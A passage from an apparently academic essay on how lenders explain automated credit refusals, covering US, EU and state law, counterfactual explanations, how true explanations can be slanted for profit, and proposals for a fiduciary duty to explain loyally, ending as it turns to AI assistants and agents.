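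A rule the CFPB announced in April 2026 may matter more. Under it, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not make lenders liable for policies that merely have a discriminatory effect. The CFPB's summary of the rule, *12 CFR Part 1002*, lists no changes to the notices that give applicants a lender's reasons. The rule took effect on 21 July 2026, according to *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's auditor. Applicants who suspect discrimination can no longer rely on statistics about a policy's effects alone under this law, so the reasons in the notice have become more valuable as evidence.

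The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The EU Court of Justice interpreted that right in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) in February 2025. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment rated the customer a poor credit risk. The Court held that the person must receive a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied, and that a complex formula would not be enough. It suggested that a company could tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. If a company claims that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, a court or data protection authority must see the material and weigh the person's right to an explanation against the company's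 interest in secrecy.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It covers systems the act treats as high-risk, including those that assess creditworthiness or screen job applicants, and applies only where EU law doesn't already provide such a right. The right was due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main duties for high-risk systems.

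California's privacy regulator has issued rules on automated technology that replaces or substantially replaces human judgment in significant decisions such as lending, housing and hiring. Businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply. Under the rules, a consumer can ask about the logic of the technology and how the business used its output. The state's privacy statute exempts data covered by federal financial privacy law, so many bank customers will get little from these rules.

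Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 and replaced it before it took effect. The new act applies from 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, a company has 30 days after an adverse decision to give the consumer a plain description of the technology's role, and the consumer can then correct wrong data and ask for human review. The state has adopted detailed rules that also cover loan servicing and debt collection, as PYMNTS's *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reported on 2 December.

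None of these laws appears to require a firm to choose the explanation that serves the recipient best. Regulation B, the rule behind the American notices, comes closest to settling which reasons a lender must give, but it selects them by how much each factor counted in the lender's decision, not by how useful they are to the applicant. In *Dun & Bradstreet*, the Court did consider usefulness, because it wanted people to be able to challenge a decision, but a person can have everything she needs for a challenge and still receive bad advice about her next application. The EU's new consumer credit directive requires lenders to take account of consumers' interests, a general duty of fair conduct that is much weaker than a duty to put those interests first.

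### Reasons and counterfactuals

Suppose a lender gives each applicant a score:

score = 0.5 × income − debt + 4 × years in current job

Income and debt are in thousands of dollars. A woman who earns $40,000, owes $10,000 and has been in her job for two years gets 20 − 10 + 8 = 18 points. She needs 22 for a loan at 24% interest, or 26 for one at 12%, so the lender turns her down.

The American notice gives the "principal reasons", the factors that counted most against the applicant. The CFPB's commentary allows lenders to identify these in several ways and describes two. A lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average among applicants who barely passed, or with the average among all applicants. It then reports the factors where she falls furthest short.

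These two methods can give different answers about the same woman. Suppose applicants who only just pass earn $44,000 on average, have been in their jobs for three years and owe $12,000. She is two points behind them on income and four behind on time in her job, so the main reason is "length of employment". If she is instead compared with all applicants, who earn $56,000 on average, have been in their jobs for two and a half years and owe $14,000, she is eight points behind on income and two behind on time in her job, so the main reason becomes "income". Both answers follow the official commentary. Neither includes her debt, because she owes less than the average in either group, even though paying off $4,000 would get her a loan at once.

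She would learn that from a counterfactual explanation, which describes a change that would have reversed the decision, for example "if you had owed $4,000 less, we would have approved you". Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed this kind of explanation in 2017, partly as a way to satisfy the GDPR. It appeals to firms because software can generate it from a model of any complexity without disclosing the rest of the model. The software usually searches for the smallest change to the applicant's data that would reverse the decision.

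In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) argue that these two kinds of explanation serve different purposes. Principal reasons justify a decision by telling the applicant what the lender held against her. A counterfactual advises her on what to change, and may never mention the factor that hurt her most if she can't easily change it. Both have to be selective, because a complete list of the factors in a large model would overwhelm anyone. The firm therefore has to decide what to leave out, with little guidance from lawmakers.

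### Why a true explanation can be bad advice

The lender could truthfully tell the woman in the example that she would have got the loan with $8,000 more income. The obvious way to earn more is to find a better-paid job. If she took one that paid $8,000 more, her income would be worth 24 points, but her time in the job would fall to zero, and her score would drop from 18 to 14. After a year there she would be back at 18, but she would have reached 22 by staying in her old job.

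Barocas and colleagues use a job change like this one to show that the features in a model differ from the actions a person can take. The formula treats income and time in the job as separate numbers, but a person can rarely change one without changing the other. A new job would have to pay $64,000 for her income alone to bring her to 22. A warning not to change jobs would have made the explanation much better, but a counterfactual normally mentions only what should change. She may not even know that the lender counts her time in the job.

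Selecting the "smallest" change is also difficult because the software has to compare dollars with years, usually by looking at how widely each number varies among past applicants. Barocas and colleagues give the example of one lender whose data equates a year in the job with $5,000 of income, and a competitor whose data equates it with $10,000. The woman here could reach 22 with either $8,000 more income or one more year in her job. By the first lender's measure, $8,000 is worth more than a year and a half, so the software would recommend waiting. By the second's, it is worth less than a year, so the software would recommend earning more, and she might then change jobs and lose four points. Neither measure accounts for how hard she would find it to wait or to earn more.

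An explanation can also help an applicant get the loan but be bad advice overall, because the lender's model doesn't account for the rest of her life. If she needs a new job for its health insurance, she would be foolish to turn it down to look more stable to a lender. Raising her income might be a harder way to get the loan than paying off a credit card, but it would also improve the rest of her life.

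The advice may also be out of date by the time she has followed it. Lenders regularly retrain their models, and they may have to because so many applicants took their advice that the old patterns no longer hold. If the woman waits a year and the lender has raised the pass mark to 24, her 22 points will no longer be enough. Wachter and colleagues wanted the law to treat a counterfactual as a promise that the lender must honor. Barocas and colleagues don't take a position on whether that is the right answer, but they take the proposal as an admission that an explanation may be useless without some guarantee.

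With more complex models, advice can also mislead applicants because increasing a helpful factor may not always improve the result. A model might favor people who have spent two to four years in a job over those who have spent five, so an applicant who follows the advice and overshoots could end up worse off than before. This can't happen with the formula above, where each extra year always adds four points.

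None of this requires bad intentions. A lender that sincerely wanted to help could still send her to the wrong job.

### The explanation that pays best

Lenders set interest rates as well as approving or refusing loans. Barocas and colleagues point out that a counterfactual explanation of a loan decision therefore has to aim at a particular rate, which the lender chooses. The lender might ask the applicant which rate she wants, choose the one it thinks is right for her, or choose the one that earns it the most.

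If the woman borrowed $10,000 for a year and repaid it at the end, she would pay $2,400 in interest at 24% and $1,200 at 12%. Suppose the $10,000 she already owes is on a credit card from the same lender, at 20% a year. Each $1,000 she pays off then costs the lender $200 a year in interest. The table shows what the lender would collect in the year of the new loan under each piece of advice, if she otherwise left the card balance alone.

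| What the lender could truthfully tell her | Score | Loan interest | Card interest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in your job another year | 22 | $2,400 | $2,000 | $4,400 |
| Pay off $4,000 | 22 | $2,400 | $1,200 | $3,600 |
| Stay in your job another two years | 26 | $1,200 | $2,000 | $3,200 |
| Pay off $4,000 and stay another year | 26 | $1,200 | $1,200 | $2,400 |
| Pay off $8,000 | 26 | $1,200 | $400 | $1,600 |

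The lender earns the most by telling her to stay in her job for another year. It would earn $4,400 that way, compared with $1,600 if she paid off $8,000 of debt. An $8,000 raise from her current employer would be worth just as much to it. Every row in the table is true, and each total the lender earns is also the amount she pays.

The interest rates give the lender a reason to aim for 22 points, whoever issued her card. Because this lender issued the card, it also has a reason to talk about her job instead of her debt. If she owed the $10,000 to another bank, the lender would have no reason to prefer either way of reaching 22 points.

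The fourth row is probably the most useful to her, because someone who needs to borrow $10,000 is unlikely to have $8,000 spare. Paying off $4,000 or waiting a year would each get her to 22, but doing both would get her to 26 and halve the cost of the loan. A lender that told her about only one of these steps would hide the cheaper loan without lying. Barocas and colleagues make the same point about a careful borrower who wants credit only at a low rate. If she learns how to qualify for a loan at a high rate, she may conclude that it is the only rate on offer.

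The $1,200 difference in loan interest is not all profit. Lenders charge more at 22 points because they expect more of those borrowers to default. If about 10 more in every 100 of them repaid nothing, the extra interest would only cover the loss, and the lender would have no reason to prefer the more expensive loan. Competition also gives the applicant some protection, since another lender might offer her 12% today. But she would have to know to look, and the explanation she was given is that her own record is the problem.

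A lender could give the expensive answer without thinking about profit. Software that looks for the smallest change that would get a refused applicant approved will always choose 22 over 26, because 22 is closer to 18. The usual technical definition of a good counterfactual therefore steers refused applicants toward the worst terms on which the lender would accept them, and an executive who noticed this would have no financial reason to fix it.

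None of the rules seems to prevent this. Under Regulation B, a notice giving "length of employment" as the reason would be accurate, and one of the two methods in the commentary would identify it as a principal reason. In Europe, the lender could say it had followed the Court of Justice's suggestion by telling her how a change in her data would have altered the result. Neither rule requires the lender to tell her that a different change would have led to a cheaper loan.

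### Explanations that move the blame

Firms also have an interest in leaving some reasons out. In *Explanation Hacking*, Sullivan and Kasirzadeh (2024) imagine a 65-year-old whom a bank's model refuses a loan mainly because he is close to retirement. The bank could truthfully tell him either that he would have got the loan if he had been five to ten years younger, or that he would have got it with $50,000 less debt and $20,000 more income. Researchers currently prefer explanations that people can act on, which they call "recourse", and by that standard the second is better because he cannot become younger. But it hides the main reason for the refusal, which might have led him to consult a lawyer.

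They compare this to a landlord whose building burned quickly because the builder had used illegal materials. When the tenants ask why the fire spread, the landlord replies that it wouldn't have if they had kept no furniture along the walls and installed several fountains. This may be true, and the tenants could even do it in their next flat, but it makes the landlord's fault look like theirs. The comparison is deliberately silly, and many refused applicants do simply owe too much, but it is a useful warning about cases in which the model itself is the problem.

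Barocas and colleagues have the same worry about race. A method that looks for the features that are easiest to change will leave out those that nobody can change, even if the decision depended on them. The applicant would then believe that the outcome had been under her control.

The American approach works better here than the European one. A US lender may take age into account in certain scoring systems, but if age was a principal reason for the refusal, the commentary requires the lender to disclose it, so a notice that mentioned only debt would break the rule. The suggestion in *Dun & Bradstreet* seems to leave more room for such a notice, since the debt explanation describes how a change in the data would have changed the result. But a court might hold that the man also has a right to know the principles the bank actually applied, including age.

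A law that requires firms to give the principal reasons for a decision protects people who might want to challenge it, while a law that requires useful counterfactuals protects people who want to apply again. A firm that can choose between them can easily give whichever kind suits it. It could send advice on reapplying to an applicant who has grounds to sue, and an unhelpful reason such as "length of employment" to one who only wants to know how to get a cheaper loan.

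### The autonomy paradox

One response is that the lender should find out what would help each applicant. For the woman in the example, it would need to know whether she has savings or is looking for another job, how soon she needs the money, and perhaps whether she is ill or planning to have a child. It could then pick the right row of the table.

An explanation is meant to give people back some control over decisions that a computer has made about them. But to make it useful, the lender must either decide what is good for the applicant, which is paternalistic, or collect a great deal of information about her life, which reduces her privacy. Barocas and colleagues call this an autonomy paradox. They doubt that a lender should read someone's social media to give her better advice. People would begin to choose their friends, or hide them, with their credit in mind.

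The paradox also has a commercial side. A lender that knew she needed the money by Friday would know how to help her and that she would likely accept a 24% rate.

People do give up privacy and control to experts without feeling less free. A client tells her lawyer embarrassing things and follows advice she only half understands. Barocas and colleagues answer that lawyers, unlike lenders, must act in their client's interest, and so suggest that a fiduciary duty on whoever gives the explanation is "worth exploring".

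A firm could also give the applicant several explanations and let her choose, since she knows her own life. Some firms, such as the credit website Credit Karma, already go further and offer simulators that show users how different steps might affect their credit score. But each explanation reveals a little more of the model. Suppose the lender told her that she would have been approved with $8,000 more income, or one more year in her job, or $4,000 less debt. If she guessed that the model adds up weighted factors, she could work out the lender's whole rule for granting a 24% loan from those three explanations and her own figures.

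A real model with hundreds of inputs would be far harder to reconstruct. Still, Barocas and colleagues expect resistance from firms that care about trade secrets or fear applicants will game the score. The fear of gaming is reasonable in some cases. A borrower could move her debt to a relative the lender can't see, and her score would rise although she owed as much as before. In other cases it is a weak excuse, because a borrower who raises her score by paying off her debts has become a safer borrower.

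### When explanation methods disagree

The loan example uses a three-term formula that anyone can check. Lenders with more complex models often can't read the reasons directly from the model, so they estimate them with separate software. Two popular tools are LIME, which fits a simple model to the complex one's behavior around a single case, and SHAP, which divides the difference between a person's score and an average score among the factors. For a simple weighted formula, SHAP usually gives the same figures as the commentary's comparison with average applicants. A lender using SHAP in the loan example could therefore change the reason it gives from "income" to "length of employment" just by changing the group it used for the average.

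Krishna and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, applied six explanation methods to models trained on four datasets, one of them about credit applicants. The methods often disagreed about which factors mattered most, in what order, and even whether a factor had counted for or against the person. The researchers also asked data scientists how they handled such disagreements. Most had no principled way to decide and relied on rules of thumb, such as trusting a favorite method.

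The people in that study wanted the right answer, but a firm might prefer a convenient one. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve Their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt and colleagues (2022) argue that most situations in which the law demands an explanation are adversarial, because the firm giving it and the person receiving it want different things. The firm picks the model, the explanation method and the method's settings, and each choice can change the reasons given. A complex model often has no agreed correct explanation to compare those reasons with, so an outsider can't show that the firm chose badly. Bordt and colleagues conclude that post-hoc explanation methods are unsuitable for achieving the legislation's aims.

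*Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou, 2023) describes strategies a firm could use to get an explanation that benefits it. Researchers have also shown that a firm could do more than choose among honest methods. It could deliberately build a model so that the usual explanation tools don't reveal the real reasons for its decisions.

Bordt and colleagues' conclusion seems right for the complex models they have in mind, but a simpler model would solve only part of the problem. If a lender used the three-term formula, there would be no doubt about how it reached a score of 18, so a false explanation could be caught. The lender could still be selective, choosing among five true pieces of advice worth between $1,600 and $4,400 to it.

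A firm's room to choose which reasons to give also varies widely between cases. Some lenders automatically refuse anyone with a recent bankruptcy, and the CFPB's commentary then requires them to disclose that specific factor, whatever method or comparison group they use. The problem of slanted explanations is greatest for people who fall slightly short on several things at once, and these are also the people who could most easily qualify next time.

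These studies show that firms can slant their explanations, but they do not document lenders doing so. To find out whether lenders do, a researcher would need to see the explanations a lender sent, the alternatives its software could have generated, and what it earned from each, and only the lender has all three. The nearest evidence is about salespeople with a similar choice. Egan and colleagues found that annuity sales responded far more strongly to brokers' interests than to investors', even though brokers had to recommend something "suitable", a requirement lenders do not face when writing a refusal.

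## What would a duty to explain in the recipient's interest require?

Barocas and colleagues suggest three remedies, one of which is a fiduciary duty on firms that explain their own decisions. A person may be unable to plan a sensible course of action from any explanation of a complex model, so she has to rely on the firm's advice. The firm may also gain if she takes one course and not another. These are the usual reasons for requiring loyalty from lawyers and trustees, and Barocas and colleagues think the case for a fiduciary duty is "especially good" here. But they give the idea only a paragraph, in which they require explanations to serve the person's best interests without working out how.

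### Deciding, disclosing and explaining

A lender could owe an applicant loyalty when it decides on her application, or only when it explains the decision. A weaker duty would let the lender give any true explanation it liked, as long as it disclosed how it chose the explanation and what it stood to gain.

A duty to make the loan decision itself in the applicant's interest could put lenders out of business, and Barocas and colleagues don't propose one. The woman in the loan example has 18 points, and she needs 22 for a loan at 24% interest or 26 for one at 12%. Suppose that 25 in every 100 people with 18 points repay nothing and the rest repay in full. If the lender acted in their interest and lent 100 of them $10,000 each at 12%, it would pay out $1 million and get back $840,000. Other borrowers would probably have to cover the missing $160,000.

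A duty to disclose is much easier to comply with, and American doctors already owe one. John Moore, the plaintiff in the Supreme Court of California case *Moore v. Regents of University of California* (1990), had leukemia, and his doctor, David Golde, recommended removing his spleen. According to Moore's complaint, which the court had to take as true at that stage, Golde had already arranged to keep parts of the spleen for research. Over the next seven years he had Moore travel from Seattle to Los Angeles to give blood, skin and bone marrow, supposedly for his health. The university patented a cell line grown from Moore's cells, and Golde acquired rights to 75,000 shares in a company that wanted to develop it.

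The court held that a doctor seeking consent must disclose any personal research or financial interest that may affect his medical judgment. Golde could not defend himself by showing that the operation was good treatment, because a reasonable patient would still want to know about the other motive. By the same reasoning, a lender would have to disclose its interest even when its advice was sound. It might write, "We earn more if you wait a year than if you pay off your card."

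The applicant may not be able to do much with that sentence. In the coin-jar experiments, people who knew about an adviser's conflict corrected for it too little, even though they could look at the jar themselves. Moore could have asked another doctor about his spleen, but a refused applicant can't ask another lender to explain the first lender's model. Barocas and colleagues regard disclosure of the method as the absolute minimum. Disclosing the method would help a regulator more than the applicant, who would learn, for instance, that the lender had used SHAP with recent borrowers as the comparison group.

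That leaves a duty to explain loyally while deciding at arm's length. The lender would be the applicant's opponent when it refused her and her adviser when it wrote to her. Although this may look odd, American law already splits one company's conduct in this way. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Varity Corp. v. Howe* (1996) concerned Massey-Ferguson, a farm equipment maker that ran its employees' benefit plan. Its parent company, Varity, wanted to get rid of the benefits it owed to workers in loss-making divisions. It had the right to end them, but instead it called the workers to a meeting and persuaded about 1,500 of them to move to a new subsidiary, where it said their benefits would be safe. The subsidiary was insolvent from its first day, and within two years the workers had lost their medical and other nonpension benefits.

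The Court held, six to three, that Varity was acting as a fiduciary when it told workers about the future of their benefits, even though it could have ended those benefits for its own business reasons. The majority added that fiduciary duties exist mainly to constrain discretion that no specific rule controls. A lender has this kind of discretion when it chooses among several true explanations.

The precedent is imperfect because Varity lied, while the lender in the example would only choose which true things to say. Varity was also the administrator of a plan the workers belonged to, and a lender has no such role toward a stranger it has just turned down. In *Hopcraft*, the UK Supreme Court accepted that someone with a duty to give disinterested information or advice can be a fiduciary. But a judge would be unlikely to find that a lender had taken on that duty by sending a refusal letter,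 so a legislature would have to impose it.

The duty to explain loyally makes the most sense of the three if a statute backs it. The lender could still refuse whomever it liked and charge what it liked. It would lose only the money it makes by steering people after refusing them. In the loan example, that is at most $2,800, the difference in profit between the most and least profitable true advice.

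### Trustees may keep their reasons to themselves

A duty of loyalty does not by itself give anyone a right to an explanation. In *Re Londonderry* (1964), a case in the England and Wales Court of Appeal, trustees had discretion to divide a family fortune among 22 descendants of a marquess. One of them, Lady Helen Walsh, thought she had received too little and asked to see, among other things, the minutes of the trustees' meetings. The judges let the trustees withhold the minutes, because trustees need not disclose their reasons for using a discretion unless someone challenges their good faith in court. The judges thought that requiring reasons would embitter the family and might make it hard to find anyone willing to serve as a trustee. Trustees, who owe some of the strictest fiduciary duties in law, can therefore usually withhold their reasons, even though an American credit card company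 must give its own.

In the High Court of Justice's *Breakspear & Ors v Ackland & Anor* (2008), the judge recounted that the rule was at least 150 years old and noted an Australian judge's suggestion that newer expectations of openness had overtaken it. Michael Kirby, another Australian judge, thought in 1992 that professional trustees could give reasons without much trouble, and that doing so would cause less strife than silence. Walls, a lawyer writing about the English case *Lewis v Tamplin*, explains that the rule covers trustees' decisions about who gets what, but not their administration of the property.

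The justifications in *Re Londonderry* for letting trustees withhold their reasons fit lenders badly. Lenders are paid, refused applicants seldom know each other, and nobody will give up lending to avoid explaining refusals. But one exception in the case fits them well. If trustees give reasons, a court may consider whether those reasons are sound. American lenders have to give reasons, so they are always in the position of a trustee who has given them.

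In the 1851 case behind the rule, the judge remarked that trustees would often be wise to report only that they had met, considered the matter and reached a conclusion. A firm that owed loyalty only when it chose to explain itself would do the same. Legislators who impose a duty to explain loyally therefore need a separate rule that requires firms to explain.

Doctors have to be more open than trustees, at least in Canada. Margaret MacDonald asked her doctor for her complete medical file, and the doctor handed over her own notes but held back reports by other doctors. The Supreme Court of Canada held in *McInerney v. MacDonald* (1992) that a patient may see everything the doctor considered in advising or treating her, although the doctor owns the physical records. It described the patient's interest in the information as something like a beneficiary's interest in a trust. The court added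 that a relationship can be fiduciary for some purposes and not for others, which helps anyone arguing that a lender could owe a duty of loyalty in its letters alone. The High Court of Australia rejected a similar claim in *Breen v Williams* (1996).

American rules on employee benefits come closest to requiring a refusal that helps the person refused. As quoted by the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, they require a plan that denies a claim to give the specific reasons in language the claimant can understand. The plan must also describe any further material that would complete the claim, explain why it is needed, and tell her that she has a right to sue. The comparison with lending is limited, because a claimant who meets the plan's terms is entitled to her benefits, whereas nobody is entitled to a loan.

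### What a loyal lender would write

Suppose a legislature has adopted the duty and the lender has just refused the woman in the loan example. The lender would start by asking her what she wants. It would probably be enough to ask what rate she hopes for, how long she can wait, and whether there are any changes she won't make. If the lender asked only after refusing her, her answers couldn't affect the refusal.

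If she wants the 12% loan, can wait a year and could put $350 a month toward her debts, the lender would look for the easiest way for her to qualify, which may not be the smallest change in the data. Barocas and colleagues imagine someone who could qualify either with a raise or by staying six months longer in his job. If getting the raise would take six months of grueling work, he might as well wait. The lender can't measure how hard each option would be, but it knows what earlier applicants did. Barocas and colleagues suggest studying people who started from a similar position and later succeeded, and a lender could do that from its own files without learning anything more about her.

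The lender would also have to account for how her circumstances change together. If it told her she needed a $16,000 raise to reach a score of 26, that would be true today but wrong by next year. She will have been in her job another year by then, so a $4,000 raise and paying $2,000 off her card would be enough.

For the woman who can save $350 a month, the letter might read like this:

> We refused your application mainly because of your short time in your job. You told us you want a loan at 12%. You would qualify if you stayed with your employer for another year and brought your card balance down from $10,000 to $6,000. Please ask us before changing jobs, because a new job would count against you. If you have done both a year from now, and nothing else has got worse, we will lend you $10,000 at 12%. Other lenders use different rules and may accept you sooner.

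She would pay $2,000 less in interest during the year of the loan than under the advice that earns the lender most.

The promise to protect her if the lender later raises its pass mark is the expensive part of the letter, because the lender carries the risk that a recession makes people with 26 points worse borrowers than they are now. Mortgage lenders take a similar risk when they lock an interest rate, but for 60 days rather than a year. A lender could limit the risk by promising to keep its pass mark and its margin over a benchmark rate, while letting the benchmark move. If it promised nothing, a loyal lender would at least have to warn her that the rules might change.

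It is debatable whether the last sentence of the letter goes far enough. If the applicant's lawyer knew that a rival lender would accept her today, the lawyer would have to tell her. A duty to explain only the lender's own decision wouldn't require the lender to do the same, and a broader duty would require the lender to act as her broker.

### How an auditor could catch a slanted letter

Nobody seems to have published a test of whether lenders choose explanations for profit. The test described here is inferred from research on annuity brokers and is not an established method. Egan and colleagues measured how far brokers' sales followed their commissions, but they couldn't have the same broker advise the same customer under different commissions. An auditor can make that comparison with software by running it on the same customer with different payoffs to the firm.

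In the loan example, the lender profits from the woman's card debt only if it issued the card. So the auditor could take 2,000 real applications and run each through the explanation software twice, once with the debt on the lender's own card and once with the same debt at another bank. Everything else would stay the same, and the scoring rule treats both debts alike. The measure of slant would be:

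slant = share of letters that mention debt when another bank holds it − share that mention debt when the lender holds it

If the letters suggested paying off debt in 60% of cases when a rival held it and in 35% when the lender did, the slant would be 25 percentage points, and the lender would need to justify it. This comparison avoids a problem Bordt and colleagues raise, that complex models often have no agreed right explanation. The auditor only needs to know that the lender's profit shouldn't change the explanation, not which explanation is right.

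A careful lender could pass the test by leaving the card's issuer out of the software and choosing, once for everybody, a setting that seldom mentions debt. The auditor would then have to look at how the lender chose the setting. If the lender had tried 20 settings and profit had nothing to do with its choice, the chance that it would adopt the one that earned it the most, after allowing for borrowers who default, would be only about one in 20. If several lenders had each adopted their most profitable setting, that would be hard to attribute to chance.

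Sullivan and Kasirzadeh compare this kind of search to p-hacking, in which researchers try one analysis after another until a result looks statistically significant. Scientists' usual remedy is to register the analysis before seeing the data. Lenders could likewise file their explanation method with a regulator before using it, along with the alternatives they tested.

The auditor should also count how many letters describe only the most expensive loan the applicant could get. Software can produce such letters without anyone intending it, but lack of intent would be no excuse under a trustee's rules. A legislature might reasonably be more lenient and punish only lenders that knew about the pattern and didn't correct it.

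An applicant sees only one letter, so she cannot run these tests. Someone with legal power to examine the lender's systems would have to run them, and the law would have to decide who must prove what. Under *McInerney*, a doctor who refuses to show a patient her records must justify the refusal. The U.S. Supreme Court was more cautious in *Metropolitan Life Insurance Co. v. Glenn* (2008). It held that an insurer that both rules on disability claims and pays them has a conflict of interest, which judges should weigh as one factor when they review a refusal. A statute could borrow from both cases. The lender's conflict alone would prove nothing, but if an audit found slanted letters, the lender would have to show an innocent reason for them.

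Damages would be easier to calculate here than for most misuse of data. If the lender steered her into a loan at 24% when she could have had one at 12%, it took $1,200 too much. She would still have to persuade a court that she would have followed the better advice, unless the law made the lender hand over the gain.

### Paternalism, privacy and competing applicants

To explain a decision in someone's interest, a lender has to form a view of what her interest is, and few people want their bank to do that. The court in *Moore* had the same worry about doctors and held that the patient decides where his interests lie. A lender follows that rule when it asks for her target rate instead of guessing it. It should also leave her to decide how to meet the target. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh point out that advice to cut "non-essential" spending involves judging what is essential, and for some people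 it would mean giving up church donations or family gatherings. The letter above mentions the card balance and leaves the rest to her.

The need for personal information, which creates the autonomy paradox, is a bigger difficulty. Three optional questions are not very intrusive, but a lender could also use the answers to charge the applicant more. The duty would have to cover the answers too, so that the lender could use them only to write the letter. The judges in *McInerney* thought of medical information in this way, as something the doctor holds for the patient's benefit. Unless the duty made answering fairly safe in this way, the applicant would do better to leave the form blank.

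The objection that applicants would game the model is weaker than it seems. Lawyers owe their clients loyalty but may not help them lie, and a lender would likewise have no duty to suggest that an applicant hide a debt by moving it to a relative. Trade secrets are a stronger objection, because a group of applicants could pool their letters to learn a good deal about the model. But a letter written in the applicant's interest needs to describe only one good route to approval, or perhaps two. It need not reveal much more than an ordinary counterfactual explanation does, though the lender would no longer choose which part to reveal.

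Applicants can also have conflicting interests. If a lender has money for 100 loans and advises 150 people to save more, and all of them do, 50 will still be turned down. Trustees face the same problem. In *Hopcraft*, the judges noted that one fiduciary may serve several people whose interests compete, and does its duty by choosing among them disinterestedly. *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (Benthall and Shekman, 2023) describes the same idea as a duty of impartiality, which doesn't require equal treatment, only that self-interest and favoritism play no part. This works tolerably for credit, because a lender with more good applicants can usually find more money to lend. It works badly for jobs. If an employer tells 200 rejected candidates that a certificate would have got them the one vacancy, that may be true of each of them, but it's bad advice if they all follow it. An employer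 could owe rejected applicants honest reasons, but it couldn't promise that acting on those reasons would get them a job.

### When the best advice is to sue

Sullivan and Kasirzadeh describe a 65-year-old whom a bank refuses mainly because he is near retirement. He may have a legal claim. If he does, a letter explaining the refusal in his interest would have to help him sue the bank.

Lawyers already have a similar duty. In 2018 the American Bar Association issued Formal Opinion 481, which requires lawyers to tell clients about their own material errors. An error is material if, for example, a disinterested lawyer would think it reasonably likely to harm the client. Legal News' *ABA issues new guidance on what a lawyer should do* quotes the opinion as saying that a lawyer may not withhold information to serve "the lawyer's own interests or convenience". Even before the opinion, according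 to *Disclosing errors*, the Lawyers Professional Responsibility Board, which oversees lawyers' conduct in Minnesota, had long held that lawyers must disclose errors that could reasonably support a malpractice claim.

A lender under the same rule would have to write to the people it had refused whenever it found that its model had misread their debts or relied on something unlawful. That would help them, since they have no other way to find out. But the precedent does not cover them. According to the ABA Journal's *Lawyers must inform current clients when they make material errors*, lawyers need not tell former clients, and someone a lender turned down last spring is at best comparable to a former client.

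The rule could also discourage lenders from looking for faults, because they would have to report every one they found. To avoid this, American credit law keeps certain voluntary tests for discrimination confidential if the lender corrects the likely violations. A loyalty duty that overrode this protection might make lenders' letters more honest but also lead them to test less, leaving their models more discriminatory.

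A more workable duty would require facts and leave out legal opinions. The bank would have to tell the man that his age was the main reason for the refusal, and correct any wrong data it knew about, but it wouldn't have to tell him that he had a case. He could take the letter to a lawyer. Every refusal could include the same statement of the right to sue, as benefit plans' letters must, so that including it wouldn't imply that the lender had broken the law. Lenders' notices in the United States already state that discrimination is illegal and name the regulator.

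This ordering also settles a dispute about what explanations are for. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh want firms to help people understand a decision before advising them how to reverse it, because people can plan better when they know which options are closed, even if they can't change that. A 65-year-old who learns that a bank is reluctant to lend to people near retirement can stop paying off debt to qualify there and apply elsewhere. So the letter should give the main reason first, then the advice.

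Facts of this kind won't help if the lender doesn't know that it is discriminating. A model may infer age from the length of a credit history, or race from an address. The letter will then truthfully report the length of the history or the address, and nobody will notice the discrimination.

### Other ways to the same end

An independent adviser would have no conflict of interest. The applicant could authorize a credit counselor to query the lender's model on her behalf. The counselor would promise to keep the model secret and would owe loyalty to the applicant alone, so she could tell the counselor things she would never tell the lender. Funding is the main difficulty, because people who have just been refused a loan are unlikely to pay for advice. Credit Karma is free to its users and earns money when they take the cards and loans it recommends. Many nonprofit credit counselors in the United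 States get part of their funding from card companies. A public subsidy would avoid that conflict and would probably cost less than supervising every lender's letters, but it would help only people who went to a counselor.

A few specific rules could achieve most of what a loyalty duty would. The law could require a lender to state the lowest rate the applicant might realistically reach within a year as well as the nearest one. It could also require the lender to warn her about any factor that would get worse if she followed its advice in the obvious way, keep its pass mark for her unchanged for 12 months, and use her answers only to write the letter. A judge could apply these rules without deciding what was in anyone's best interests. Together they would stop most of the slanting in the loan example. A general duty would still be worth having because it would cover tricks that legislators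 hadn't thought of and could take away the lender's profit. Richards and Hartzog want the same combination of broad and narrow duties for data.

Legislators could also regulate the decision rather than the letter. If a lender had to offer every borrower the same rate, it would have no target rate to choose. But a lender that charged everyone 12% would turn away people who now qualify at 24%, and some of them would prefer the expensive loan to none. A law that made lenders use simple scoring formulas would let anyone check the reasons, but it might make the lenders' predictions less accurate.

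A rule on the decision can also help in a way no letter can. If lenders weren't allowed to count time in a job, the woman could take the better-paid job at once and strengthen her application. Lenders would lose a fact that helps them predict who will repay, and other borrowers would pay higher rates as a result.

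## Is the case stronger when an AI system advises people or acts for them?

A lender advises a rejected applicant only in the letter explaining the refusal, whereas people go to an AI assistant such as ChatGPT for advice. They describe their debts and marriages to it in full sentences, not the few words they would type into a search engine, and it often answers with one recommendation instead of a page of links. Companies also sell AI agents, which run on the same kind of language model as a chatbot but carry out tasks in several steps. An agent told to arrange a vacation can compare flights, pick one and pay with the user's saved card.

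People who advise others or act for them usually owe them loyalty. Under agency law, which governs people who act on someone else's behalf, a person who agrees to buy a painting for a collector may not take a secret commission from the seller. The car buyers in *Hopcraft* lost partly because no dealer had offered to act for them. A company that offers to do someone's shopping comes much closer to making such an offer.

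### How a provider earns from worse advice

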